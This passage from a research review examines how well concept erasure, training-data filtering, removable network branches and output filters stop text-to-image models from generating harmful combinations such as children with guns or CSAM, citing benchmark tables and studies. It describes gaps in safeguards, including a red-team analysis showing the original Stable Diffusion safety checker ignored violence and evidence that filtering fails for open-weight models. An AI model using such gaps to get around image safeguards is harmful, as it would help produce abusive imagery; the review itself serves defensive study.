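| SAFREE | 91.4% | 64.7% | 85.7% |
| SAeUron | 78.4% | 59.0% | 89.2% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 58.8% | 89.1% |
| SalUn | 93.7% | 58.4% | 90.2% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
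| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

STEREO's scores on the five separate targets average 98.5%, not 99.8%, but with either figure, no method exceeds both 90% erasure and 80% preservation of neighbouring concepts. Most methods mainly damage neighbouring concepts and have little effect on unrelated ones.

Many of these methods fall well short of the best possible trade-off between erasing the target and keeping its neighbours. CPE erases as much as SLD when the prompt names the target, and it keeps 13 points more of the neighbours. TRUST erases more than SalUn and also keeps more of the neighbours. It misses the 80% line, which is arbitrary, by less than four points.

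The trade-off also depends on what counts as a neighbour. STEREO kept only 1.8% of the model's accuracy on the neighbours of "dog", which are all dogs themselves. This evaluation counts labradors that survive the erasure of "dog" as a success, whereas the benchmark by Saha and colleagues counts cars that survive the erasure of "vehicle" as a failure.

Cat is a fairer test because four of its five neighbours are the lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. STEREO kept 27.6% of the accuracy on cat's neighbours. AdvUnlearn kept 72.4% and removed every cat. ESD kept 87.4%, but a cat still appeared in 34% of the images generated from prompts for one. Removing a concept therefore trades off against preserving its neighbours, even when most of them are different animals.

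Some targets can be erased with little damage to neighbouring concepts. SEOT erased castles from 98.0% of images and kept 98.2% of the accuracy on their neighbours, and AdvUnlearn also passed both thresholds on castle. ESD passed both on snake, one of five targets that Wang and colleagues added later. Castle and snake have the lowest κ of the ten targets, and no method with separate results passed both thresholds on any of the other eight. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating κ before erasure to predict which targets will be hard to remove without harming their neighbours.

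Among the five added targets, however, κ mattered much less than the choice of method. Averaged over four methods, preservation of neighbours fell only from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83). For snake alone, preservation was 81.3% with ESD and 25.1% with STEREO.

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ESD on two newer models, SDXL and FLUX. On SDXL, ESD erased cats from 99% of images and kept 90.9% of the accuracy on neighbours. The figures were 91% and 85.0% for castles, and 77% and 77.1% for dogs. Cats and castles therefore passed both thresholds, but the SDXL results don't include context prompts, which might have brought the targets back. On FLUX, ESD erased 78% to 85% of the targets but kept only 36% to 41% of the accuracy on neighbours, compared with 95% to 99% on unrelated concepts. ESD's settings differed between models, so these results can't show that FLUX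 is inherently harder to edit.

None of the ten targets is a harmful concept, so nobody can read the cost of erasing "gun" from these results.

### Similar concepts and familiar pairs

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, covered more kinds of relation with EraseBench, a benchmark of over 100 concepts. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to check whether the model could still draw related ones. For example, they checked for tigers after erasing "cat", Cézanne's style after erasing Van Gogh's, and one half of a familiar pair after erasing the other, such as a key after "lock". The first column below shows how often the erased object still appeared, and the others show how often the model drew what it should have kept.

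| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE preserves the other concepts best but is the least thorough at erasing the target. Receler, which adds small trained layers to remove the target from the cross-attention output, erases objects most thoroughly, but the model loses about a third of its accuracy on pairs. A lock and a key don't look alike, so visual resemblance can't explain this loss. A likelier cause is that the two often appear together in the training data.

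An image can pass CLIP's test and still be worse than those the original model produced. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with UCE, an automatic score that is higher for less distorted images fell from 87.7 to 72.4. Eleven people who compared images from the original model and UCE also tended to prefer the quality of the original's images and saw fewer distortions in them.

In one of EraseBench's tests on sensitive concepts, the developer erases "gun", which should also remove "firearm" but leave "weapon" intact. The summary for the sensitive concepts combines erasure and preservation in a single score, so it doesn't show how well the models still drew weapons.

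### The harmless part of a prompt

A developer who erases "gun" from a model would still want it to draw the child when someone asks for a child with a gun. In *Six-CD*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured whether the harmless part of a prompt survives erasure. They wrote each prompt in two versions, such as "Mickey Mouse is eating a burger" and the same prompt without Mickey Mouse. They gave the edited model the full version, then used CLIP to compare its picture with the harmless version. In one example, a method called SDD removed Iron Man from a scene by a lake but also removed the requested fireworks.

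Ren and colleagues tested ten methods, and with all of them the harmless part of a prompt came out worse than an entirely harmless prompt. They first took the two scores from different sets of prompts, but the result was nearly always the same when they used matching prompts. In a separate check, 15 people compared pairs of images, and their choices agreed with the CLIP score 87% of the time.

A low score for the harmless part can mean that a method removed too much, or that it left some of the target in the picture, which also makes the picture less similar to the harmless prompt. The method EMCID, for example, hardly reduced nudity, which was detected in 80.6% of images compared with 81.0% before, and its scores for the harmless part were lower too.

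Damage to similar concepts also accumulates as more concepts are removed. Ren and colleagues removed up to 50 celebrities and checked whether the model could still draw 44 others. After one removal, only ESD did much damage. After ten, UCE did too. After 50, only three methods preserved the others well. Of these, EMCID removed the targets less effectively than other methods, and two barely removed them at all. A provider with a long list of banned concepts could therefore do much more damage to similar concepts than tests of single concepts suggest.

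### Drawing two things together

Erasure can also weaken a model's general ability to combine things. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods and variants, then gave the edited models unrelated prompts, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". They used two standard benchmarks to test whether a model draws the requested objects and gives each one the right colour, position and number. The table shows selected results, and its last column gives the change in the score for matching colours to objects.

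| Method | Nudity erased | One object drawn | Two objects drawn | Colour matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 92.5% | 35.1% | – |
| ACE | 99.5% | 93.8% | 34.3% | −2% |
| SPM | 59.0% | 94.7% | 32.3% | −3% |
| UCE | 93.5% | 92.8% | 26.8% | −2% |
| MACE | 89.5% | 89.7% | 24.2% | −26% |
| ESD | 93.0% | 90.3% | 24.0% | −27% |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 93.1% | 19.9% | −52% |
| SalUn | 100% | 32.8% | 3.5% | −66% |

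After erasure with AdvUnlearn, the model draws single objects as well as the original does, but it draws two objects together only a little over half as often. A test of single objects would not have detected this loss. ESD reduced how often the model drew the right number of objects from 28.1% to 20.9%. Scores for object position fell by 41% on average across all the methods, although the original model was already poor at this.

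Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing nudity and composing pictures, but ACE is a clear exception. It erased nearly all the nudity, and its average composition scores did not fall. It did, however, weaken the model on harmless prompts related to nudity. When the researchers removed the nudity from the prompts, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's images matched the new prompts 15% less well than the original model's did. The drop was 2% for UCE and 65% for AdvUnlearn.

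A model that struggles to draw two things together will presumably draw fewer children with guns, as did the weaker models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but also fewer children with dogs. A safety test that counts only harmful images would record the first drop as a success for the edit and miss the second.

### Protecting more and choosing a better anchor

Some researchers accept that erasure damages other concepts but think better methods can keep the damage small. CPE, TRUST and SAFREE, three of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues compared, are designed to protect other concepts. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods achieve better compromises but do not eliminate the trade-off. Their comparison put UCE at a disadvantage, because it can take a list of concepts to keep but was not given one.

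A protected list can weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list one by one, their sample images of those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied the anchor, the target's replacement. They chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles, and erased them one at a time with an empty prompt as the anchor. Most of the damage stayed within the target's group. The exceptions were the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells) and the oboe, which the model drew worse no matter which concept was erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so the concepts a model draws least reliably may be the most easily damaged.

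Erasing "gun" also did little damage to the 25 concepts apart from those two. None of the 25 is a weapon, though, so the test didn't measure damage to concepts such as swords or toy guns.

Bui and colleagues then tried seven anchors for the same target. A synonym did the least damage but failed to erase the target. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best anchor was a closely related concept that is not a synonym, such as a moving van in place of a garbage truck.

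Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such an anchor automatically. Writing D for the edited model's noise prediction, D₀ for the original's and a for the anchor, it looks for the anchor that makes this sum largest, while training changes the model to make it smaller:

‖D(target) − D₀(a)‖² + λ‖D(a) − D₀(a)‖²

The first term is small for synonyms of the target, so the search avoids them. The second is large for concepts that the edit disturbs, which are usually close to the target. Training then teaches the model to draw the anchor when prompted for the target, and to leave the anchor unchanged. λ sets the balance between the two. The anchor can be a mixture of several words.

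Bui and colleagues tested AGE by erasing five everyday things at once and keeping five others. They counted a concept as present if it was among a classifier's five best guesses:

| Method | Erased concepts absent | Other concepts present |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Concept ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
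| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |

AGE preserves far more than the next best method, AP, and erases almost as much. Counting only the classifier's first guess, AGE preserved 73.6%, compared with 55.2% for AP and 78.0% for the original model. These results don't refute the trade-off that Wang and colleagues found, because the ten objects tested are mostly unrelated, such as a church and a garbage truck. Testing AGE on lynxes after erasing "cat" would be more informative.

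AGE also reduced nudity. A detector found exposed body parts in 1.5% of its images, compared with 1.7% for AP and 3.4% for UCE, though AP did better when the detector was set to be more sensitive. While searching for an anchor during training, AGE found words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

A close anchor for a harmful concept can also be harmful. For example, the concept closest to "gun" may be another weapon. Choosing an anchor for a harmful combination is easier, because removing one part often leaves an acceptable picture. Kumari and colleagues used "kids" as the anchor for "kids with guns", which fits the advice to pick something close but different.

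### Erasing "child" or "weapon" outright

A provider could avoid the difficulties of erasing a combination by completely erasing one of its parts. None of these studies measured what people would lose if it did, so what follows is based on reasoning.

News sites need pictures of children for articles about school meals, vaccination and custody law. Generated pictures can be useful because no real child has to appear beside a story about abuse or illness. If a model could not generate children, teachers would also lose pictures for road safety lessons. If it could not generate weapons, news sites could not use it to illustrate articles about arms control or knife crime. A leaflet about locking guns away from children needs both concepts, and a history book might show a medieval siege, soldiers in a trench or children working in a cotton mill.

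The loss would probably spread further. Erasing "child" could damage pictures of teenagers, or of parents holding babies. If weapons and soldiers behave like locks and keys, erasing one could make the model worse at drawing the other. Erasure might also fail to give the provider the protection it wanted, because a model that had lost "weapon" might still draw rifles, just as models that had lost "vehicle" still drew cars.

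Blocking only the combination would prevent far fewer legitimate images than erasing a whole concept, but it would still prevent some. For example, a campaign against the recruitment of child soldiers may need a picture of a child with a rifle.

These users do have alternatives. Newspapers have photo archives, and a generated picture is not evidence of what a cotton mill looked like. To prevent sexual imagery of children, a provider could reasonably decide to give up all pictures of children. That decision is much harder to defend for children with guns, because the harm is usually smaller and the provider would lose just as many harmless pictures.

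## Does removing a concept from the training data prevent the combination?

Concept filtering keeps a concept out of the training data, which is meant to avoid the problems of erasure. Deleting only the images of a harmful combination does little to prevent it, because the model can learn the parts from other images and combine them. Deleting every image of one part works better, but the model would also lose the ability to depict that part in harmless images, and current detectors miss some of the images that need to be deleted.

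### Joining concepts seen apart

Suppose a training set includes 70,000 images that show children and 20,000 that show guns, and 200 of these show both. If the developer deletes those 200, the model still learns from 69,800 images of children and 19,800 images of guns.

*Pristine Models* (Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model combined concepts that never appeared together in its training data. The researchers trained the model on handwritten digits, where 0 to 4 were always thin and 5 to 9 came in both thin and thick versions. The trained model still drew thick versions of 0 to 4.

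Rajan and colleagues considered this a success. They treated the digits 5 to 9 as forbidden and wanted the model to learn thickness from those digits without being able to draw them. But the model drew a thick 3, even though that combination was also missing from the training data. Their network was specially designed to encourage this kind of transfer, and they show sample images instead of a success rate, so we can't tell from the experiment how often an ordinary model would do the same.

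Sethi and colleagues found that ordinary diffusion models drew most unseen pairings of shape and colour correctly. Their tests of size and position are more informative about filtering, because they compare the gap left by deleting the images of a combination with the gap left by deleting every image of one part. After training on three quarters of the pairings of size and position, the models got the size right for 99.7% of the missing pairings. When the requested size was outside the training range, they got it right only 21.8% of the time, even at familiar positions. Removing a part therefore seems a much stronger defence than removing a combination, at least for simple drawings.

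*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), an earlier controlled study, also used images of geometric objects, each labelled with the concepts in it. Its title describes how the ability to combine concepts develops. If a model draws each of two parts correctly half the time, and the two succeed independently, it draws both correctly a quarter of the time. If it draws each part correctly 95% of the time, it draws both correctly about 90% of the time. A weak model may therefore seem unable to draw a harmful combination, while a slightly better one may draw it often. Okawa and colleagues also point out that full-size models compose some complicated concepts but fail unpredictably at others that look no harder. A few failed attempts are therefore poor evidence that a model can't draw a combination.

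### A legal definition with two parts

The clearest legal case of a harmful combination is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The US Department of Justice defines it as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites this definition and treats its two elements as separate concepts.

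A developer must remove any CSAM from a dataset, since a model can reproduce what it was trained on. But the remaining data can still include ordinary pictures of children and legal pornography of adults, which together contain both elements of the definition of CSAM.

In *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human advise developers of open-source models to make their best efforts to keep images, videos and recordings of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. They advise this because some models can combine the two. They expect the measure to have a significant effect, but warn that cleaning a dataset too thoroughly can weaken a model's other abilities.

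Under this advice, the developer can choose which concept to remove. A model for general use could keep its pictures of children and drop the adult content, which would affect teachers and newspapers very little. But filtering adult content is difficult because "sexually explicit" is harder to define than "under 18". Creţu and colleagues point to Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers left out the images that an automatic score rated as most explicit. Other researchers later found that the model could still generate sexually explicit content.

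The specific advice to separate the two kinds of image applies only to open-source models. Thorn advises all developers, more generally, to address the risk of having both in the training data. The stricter advice may leave out closed models because their providers can also check prompts and finished images.

### What the companies have promised

Thorn's *Generative AI principles* lists 11 companies that have publicly committed to the principles: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promises to develop models that proactively address child safety risks and to publish a transparency report every year from 2025. Invoke (2024) announced that it had joined the same effort. Runway is not among the 11, but its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes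 an approach closely aligned with the principles, including safeguards for training data.

These promises don't necessarily include separating images of children from adult content. In *Adopting safety by design principles* (2024), OpenAI commits to sourcing training data responsibly, detecting and removing sexual abuse and exploitation material, and reporting confirmed abuse material to the authorities. A company could do all of this and still train a model on both images of children and adult content.

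A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that leading companies had filtered several training datasets for abusive material. It also warned that removing CSAM from the data "isn't enough" and that more companies needed measures to prevent harmful combinations. The companies supplied the information, and Thorn did not verify it.

### Finding every image of a child

Creţu and colleagues tested how well a developer could follow the advice by filtering images of children out of the training data. They define a child as any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of the body. If the definition excluded artworks, a model could still learn from them what children look like.

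Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors. Some searched captions for words such as "toddler" or used a language model to read the caption. Others estimated the ages of faces or asked a model that can interpret images a question about the picture. The main test used 10,000 images of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. Human annotators agreed on all but 63 of them and found a child in 1,675. The researchers also labelled 2,000 images themselves from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with faces, and found a child in 237.

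The table shows the detector of each kind that found the most children.

| Test images | Detector uses | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best detector on CC3M combined an image model called LLaVA with a search of the captions for 556 terms, and flagged an image if either one found a child. Only 35% of the flagged images showed a child. Many of the false alarms probably occurred because the search also matched terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

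Even a small miss rate leaves many images in a large collection. About 41.9% of CC3M's 2,267,817 images show people, 16.9% of those show a child, and the detector misses 6.1% of the children:

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800 child images left

LAION-Face has 34,325,695 images, of which about 11.9% show a child. The same detector found only 87.3% of them there, so it missed 12.7%:

34,325,695 × 0.119 × 0.127 ≈ 519,000 child images left

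The second estimate is less certain because the miss rate comes from only 237 child images, so the true number could plausibly be a third higher or lower. Creţu and colleagues had a better detector, the one that found 92.4%, but it took 7.5 seconds per image. Checking all of LAION-Face one image at a time would have taken about eight years.

The filter also removed 27.2% of CC3M, although only about 7% of the collection shows children, so roughly three quarters of the deleted images had no child in them. Commercial developers train on much larger collections. If a set of two billion images had the same proportion of pictures showing children, and the filter missed the same share of them, more than eight million would remain after filtering.

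### Children wearing glasses

Measuring how much the missed images matter requires training a model on the filtered data and testing it. Creţu and colleagues could not test for CSAM, for legal and ethical reasons, so they tested for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for the sexual conduct in the legal definition. They trained one model on each full collection and one on each filtered collection, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human raters then judged the images the models generated.

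They measured protection by the number of attempts a person would need. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose a defence lowers r from 50% to 5%. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success rises from 5 to 59. Each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed, but 59 attempts would not deter anyone determined. A strong defence has to make the required number of attempts impractically large.

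Creţu and colleagues concluded that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight models. They also concluded that even a perfect filter would not protect an open-weight model.

The researchers chose glasses partly because wearing them can change how easily a viewer recognises the person as a child. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child with glasses, and that a model may not be equally able to produce both. For example, all their test images are built around faces. A more complex combination might be harder for a model to draw, in which case the filter would protect better than the test suggests. But commercial models are more capable than the ones in the study and train on far more data, which would make the filter protect less.

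Another weakness of the stand-in is that the full collections probably contained pictures of children with glasses, since many children wear them, and a few of those pictures probably survived the filter. The test therefore measures how well a model draws a combination after losing most of its examples of one part, not whether it would join two parts that never appeared together in its training data.

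Creţu and colleagues also tested filtering on its own, while the provider of a closed model would normally add other safeguards.

### Testing for the real thing

The law may become less of an obstacle to direct tests, at least in the United Kingdom. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that developers there could be criminally liable for creating child abuse material even when testing a model's safeguards. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes the government's response, which is to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to run tests. In December 2025, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol, written with the UK's AI Security Institute, that covers everything from training a model to hosting its output. The institute presents the protocol and the new testing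 powers as parts of one approach.

Authorised testers could check whether the results for glasses also hold for illegal material, but they could not prove that a model is safe. As Creţu and colleagues point out, that would require trying every possible prompt with every possible starting noise.

Thorn suggests an indirect test for developers who can't lawfully run a direct one. They can check separately whether the model generates adult sexual content and realistic children. If it readily generates both and is good at combining concepts in general, the risk is probably high. This fits Okawa and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to produce a combination depends on its ability to produce each part, but Thorn describes the evidence as unsettled.

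### Playgrounds and mothers

Like erasure, filtering can damage concepts that often appear with the target. A filter that deletes pictures of children also deletes the playgrounds and mothers in them. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models with "playground", "woman" and "mother", 50 times each, and had people rate the images.

The model trained on filtered LAION-Face images was worse at generating playgrounds, but the one trained on filtered CC3M images was not. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and most faces in a playground belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of its playground images. More than half of CC3M's images show no people, which left plenty of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

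Filtering did not make women harder for the models to draw, and it sometimes made mothers easier. Creţu and colleagues suggest that mothers are easier to learn when fewer pictures of them include a child. But the filtered models drew mothers who looked older, whichever dataset they had trained on. With LAION-Face, filtering also made images of women and mothers look more like paintings and less like photographs.

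False alarms caused some of this. When Creţu and colleagues used a detector that wrongly flagged far fewer images, the mothers generated by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, and the women no longer looked more like paintings. With CC3M, however, the second detector caused new problems. The model generated fewer playgrounds, and the mothers looked more like paintings.

A general measure of image quality showed no significant change in most comparisons, so a developer who relied on it would probably have missed the shift in how mothers looked. Creţu and colleagues expect larger training datasets to make the missing concepts easier to draw again, because more examples would survive the filter. They don't expect larger datasets to correct the shift in how mothers look, since the filter would still remove younger mothers more often than older ones.

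OpenAI took a more drastic approach with a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers trained this version on data from which they had filtered out all people, and afterwards could not get it to draw a person of any kind. Filtering out people is easier than filtering out children because it doesn't require judging anyone's age, and it removes both parts of the legal definition at once. But the resulting model can't draw a nurse, a crowd or a bus driver, and Creţu and colleagues note that every existing commercial or open model is far more general.

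### A branch that can be removed

Rajan and colleagues try to preserve the useful things an unwanted image can teach a model. A model could learn about sand, shadows and camera angles from a photograph of a rifle on a beach, but ordinary training on it would also teach the model to draw rifles. Their method keeps the photograph in the training data and directs what the model learns about rifles into a part of the network that the developer later removes.

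First, a language model splits the caption. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "An assault rifle" and "A dark object resting on sand". The first caption goes to a restricted branch of each attention layer and the second to a shared branch, and each branch has its own matrices. The layer then adds both results to its current representation of the image, x:

new x = x + shared result + restricted result

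Captions of permitted images go through the same split. For instance, "A brown dog standing on grass" would become "A dog" and "A brown object standing on grass". The first part goes to a third branch, for permitted subjects. The shared branch learns from every image but never receives the word "rifle". After training, the developer deletes the restricted branch and keeps the other two.

The design encourages this separation but can't guarantee it. The shared branch still trains on pictures with rifles in them, and all images pass through the same layers outside the attention mechanism.

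Rajan and colleagues first tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They permitted 131 classes, nearly all dogs and their wild relatives, and restricted the other 869. They compared three ways of training, using both a U-Net like Stable Diffusion's and a newer transformer design. A classifier judged whether each image showed the requested class. The last column gives the distance from real photographs (FID) for permitted classes (lower is better).

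| Network | Training | Permitted class drawn | Restricted class drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | All images | 82% | 67% | 7.92 |
| U-Net | Permitted images only | 80% | 2% | 10.72 |
| U-Net | Pristine | 81% | 0% | 8.35 |
| Transformer | All images | 83% | 56% | 6.68 |
| Transformer | Permitted images only | 79% | 0% | 8.23 |
| Transformer | Pristine | 91% | 0% | 7.32 |

With its restricted branch removed, the Pristine model draws almost no restricted classes, and its images of dogs are better than those of a model trained only on permitted images. When Rajan and colleagues switched on the restricted branch of the U-Net instead of the permitted one, the model drew the restricted class 42% of the time, so that branch does hold much of what the model learned about restricted classes. Erasing concepts after training worked less well. UCE, the closed-form editing method, still left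 restricted classes in 7% of images and raised FID to 12.43.

As with erasure, the models still generated some restricted classes when the prompt described them without naming them. The U-Net did so for 2.8% of such prompts and the transformer for 6.2%, compared with 32% and 40% for the models trained on all images.

Dogs are a favourable test because they resemble each other and look unlike most of the restricted classes. Rajan and colleagues also tried 150 permitted classes chosen at random. The Pristine U-Net still drew few restricted classes (2%), but it drew the permitted ones only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on all images and 55% for the one trained only on permitted images. Its pictures had a much better FID than the latter's. The Pristine transformer drew 39% of permitted classes, halfway between the other two transformers.

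### Restricting 11 concepts at once

The second test is closer to how developers train real models. It used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images that often show several things at once. Rajan and colleagues restricted 11 categories, including children, firearms, bladed weapons, copyrighted characters and famous artworks. They included some harmless categories among the 11, such as dogs and denim, to test whether the method works for any concept. An automatic labeller found at least one restricted category in about 38% of the images.

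For this test, the researchers used only two branches. Permitted images trained the shared branch with their whole captions, and images with restricted content also trained the restricted branch. They then prompted each model for restricted concepts 5,500 times and measured how well it followed permitted prompts on two standard benchmarks.

| Training | Restricted concept drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
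|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.4% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Pristine | 13.3% | 82.31 | 5.02 |
| Permitted images only | 5.9% | 79.30 | 4.79 |

Pristine recovers some of the quality lost to filtering, about 60% on one benchmark and about 30% on the other. But it draws restricted concepts at an average rate of 13% across 11 categories, more than twice the filtered model's rate. A provider might accept 13% for denim or a copyrighted character, but not for something illegal. The rate for firearms or children could also be well above or below the average.

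The judge model was instructed to reject a category if the picture of it was malformed. It could therefore count a badly drawn gun as no gun, which may make the two safer models look safer than they are. The method also depends on the labeller's accuracy. If the labeller misses the gun in an image, the whole caption goes to the shared branch, which the developer keeps. Creţu and colleagues' results for children show how easily a labeller can miss a concept.

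A developer can delete the restricted branch before releasing an open-weight model, so people who download the model can't switch it back on. Rajan and colleagues did not test what happens when someone changes the released model, but Creţu and colleagues found that even perfect filtering does not protect open-weight models, so deleting the branch probably wouldn't either.

### Could a branch hold a combination?

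All 11 restricted categories in Rajan and colleagues' study are single concepts. They did not test harmful combinations of permitted concepts, such as a child with a gun, and their method seems poorly suited to such combinations.

Suppose a developer permits pictures of children and pictures of guns but restricts pictures that show both. The restricted pictures would train the restricted branch, but the shared branch would still learn about children from pictures of birthday parties and about guns from pictures of shooting ranges. After the developer deleted the restricted branch, the model would still have learned both concepts. Deleting 200 such pictures from a training set of a million leaves the same problem.

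The method may even make the problem worse, because it is designed to let the remaining model freely combine the concepts it has learned. In one test, Rajan and colleagues prompted three models for dogs made of bronze, moss and other materials that were common among restricted classes but rare among dogs. They scored each image by its similarity to a reference picture. The Pristine model scored 0.740, compared with 0.689 for the model trained only on permitted images and 0.771 for the one trained on everything. The Pristine model had learned the materials from the restricted classes and applied them to dogs.

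The method also keeps the relation between two things when it splits captions. In one example from the CC12M test, an image shows the Joker, the comic-book villain, holding a handgun. The restricted caption identifies object 1 as the Joker and object 2 as a handgun. The shared caption describes object 1 holding object 2, so the shared branch learns about holding, which is a large part of what makes a picture of a child holding a gun harmful.

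A developer could change the split to send the relation to the restricted branch. The split does make some difference. When Rajan and colleagues moved words for materials, such as "bronze" for a bronze teapot, from the shared caption to the restricted one, the score for dogs made of those materials fell from 0.711 to 0.681. But the model could still learn how people hold guns from pictures of adults, and how children hold things from pictures of children with umbrellas.

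Restricting one part of the combination would work better. If the developer puts firearms in the restricted branch and then removes that branch, the model should rarely draw a child with a gun, but it would also rarely draw guns in other images, such as a soldier holding one. This method would still preserve some of the quality that filtering loses.

A developer could also give children and guns separate removable branches and never switch both on for the same image. The model could then draw either one but not both. None of these studies has tried this. Each branch would have to contain almost everything the model learned about its concept, but the single branch in the CC12M test left restricted concepts in 13% of images. The provider would have to choose a branch for each prompt, and the model would be unable to draw harmless pictures that need both, such as a family looking at muskets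 in a museum. In an open-weight release, the developer would have to leave one branch out, because anyone who downloaded both could switch them on together.

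## What can filters on prompts and images do about combinations?

Because filters work outside the model, a filter can allow pictures of children and pictures of guns but block pictures of children with guns. That rule is hard to build into the model's parameters or training data. Many filters can't apply it, though, because they score one harmful category at a time. OpenAI now has a more general model judge the whole scene, which could handle combinations better, but it doesn't publish separate error rates for them. Neither kind of filter stops someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

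### Scoring one category at a time

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model for checking text and images. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it scores 13 categories, but only six apply to images: three kinds of self-harm content, sexual content, violence and graphic violence. "Violence" means a depiction of death, violence or physical injury. A picture of a child calmly holding a rifle or drinking wine shows none of these. Developers can't combine the scores to detect such pictures either, because the model has no score for children or weapons in an image.

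One of the 13 categories describes a combination, sexual content that includes someone under 18, but it applies only to text. On OpenAI's text test, the model's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.872 for this category and 0.950 for sexual content in general, where 1 is perfect. The combination may be harder to recognise, but this measure also tends to be lower for rarer categories, so the gap is only weak evidence of that.

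### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with an image filter that contained a simple rule about combinations. The code is public, in Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* (2023). CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into a vector v. The software then compares v with 17 stored vectors, each of which represents an unwanted concept and has its own threshold. It replaces the picture with a black image if, for any concept i,

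cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

Here cᵢ is the stored vector, tᵢ is its threshold, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The adjustment a is normally 0. The code also contains three "special care" vectors, and if the picture is close enough to any of them, a becomes 0.01, which makes the filter stricter for all 17 concepts. For example, a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.200 would normally pass, but the filter would block it if it also matched a special care vector.

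The code stores the vectors but not the names of the concepts they represent. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the concepts in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. All 17 concern nudity or sexual content, and the three special care vectors represent children. None of the concepts covers violence or gore, so the filter did not block violent pictures, even of children. Rando and colleagues argue that keeping the concepts secret was itself harmful, because developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not see this gap and fill it.

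A match with "child" never blocks a picture by itself, so the checker responds to a combination. But it would block sexual content without a child too, so the rule only makes the filter stricter about content it already blocks. A rule for children with guns has to allow guns when no child is present. The same formula could do this if a developer set the threshold for "gun" at 1.1, which no picture can reach because a cosine can't exceed 1, and lowered it by 0.9 when the picture resembles a child. The developer would need a separate adjustment for each concept, because the published code applies the same adjustment to the whole list.

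Even this version would compare only one vector per picture with each concept, and CLIP matches attributes to objects poorly, so it could not reliably distinguish a child aiming a pistol from a child walking past a musket in a museum. The original checker also raised many false alarms. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) rejected it for research on image editing for that reason, but considered it suitable for warning users.

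### What image services do now

OpenAI's image service checks a request at several points. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes blocks on prompts, classifiers that look for CSAM in finished images, and a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies to them. The later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
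2. The monitor checks the prompt and any uploaded pictures. Analysing them together can catch a harmful edit to a harmless photograph.
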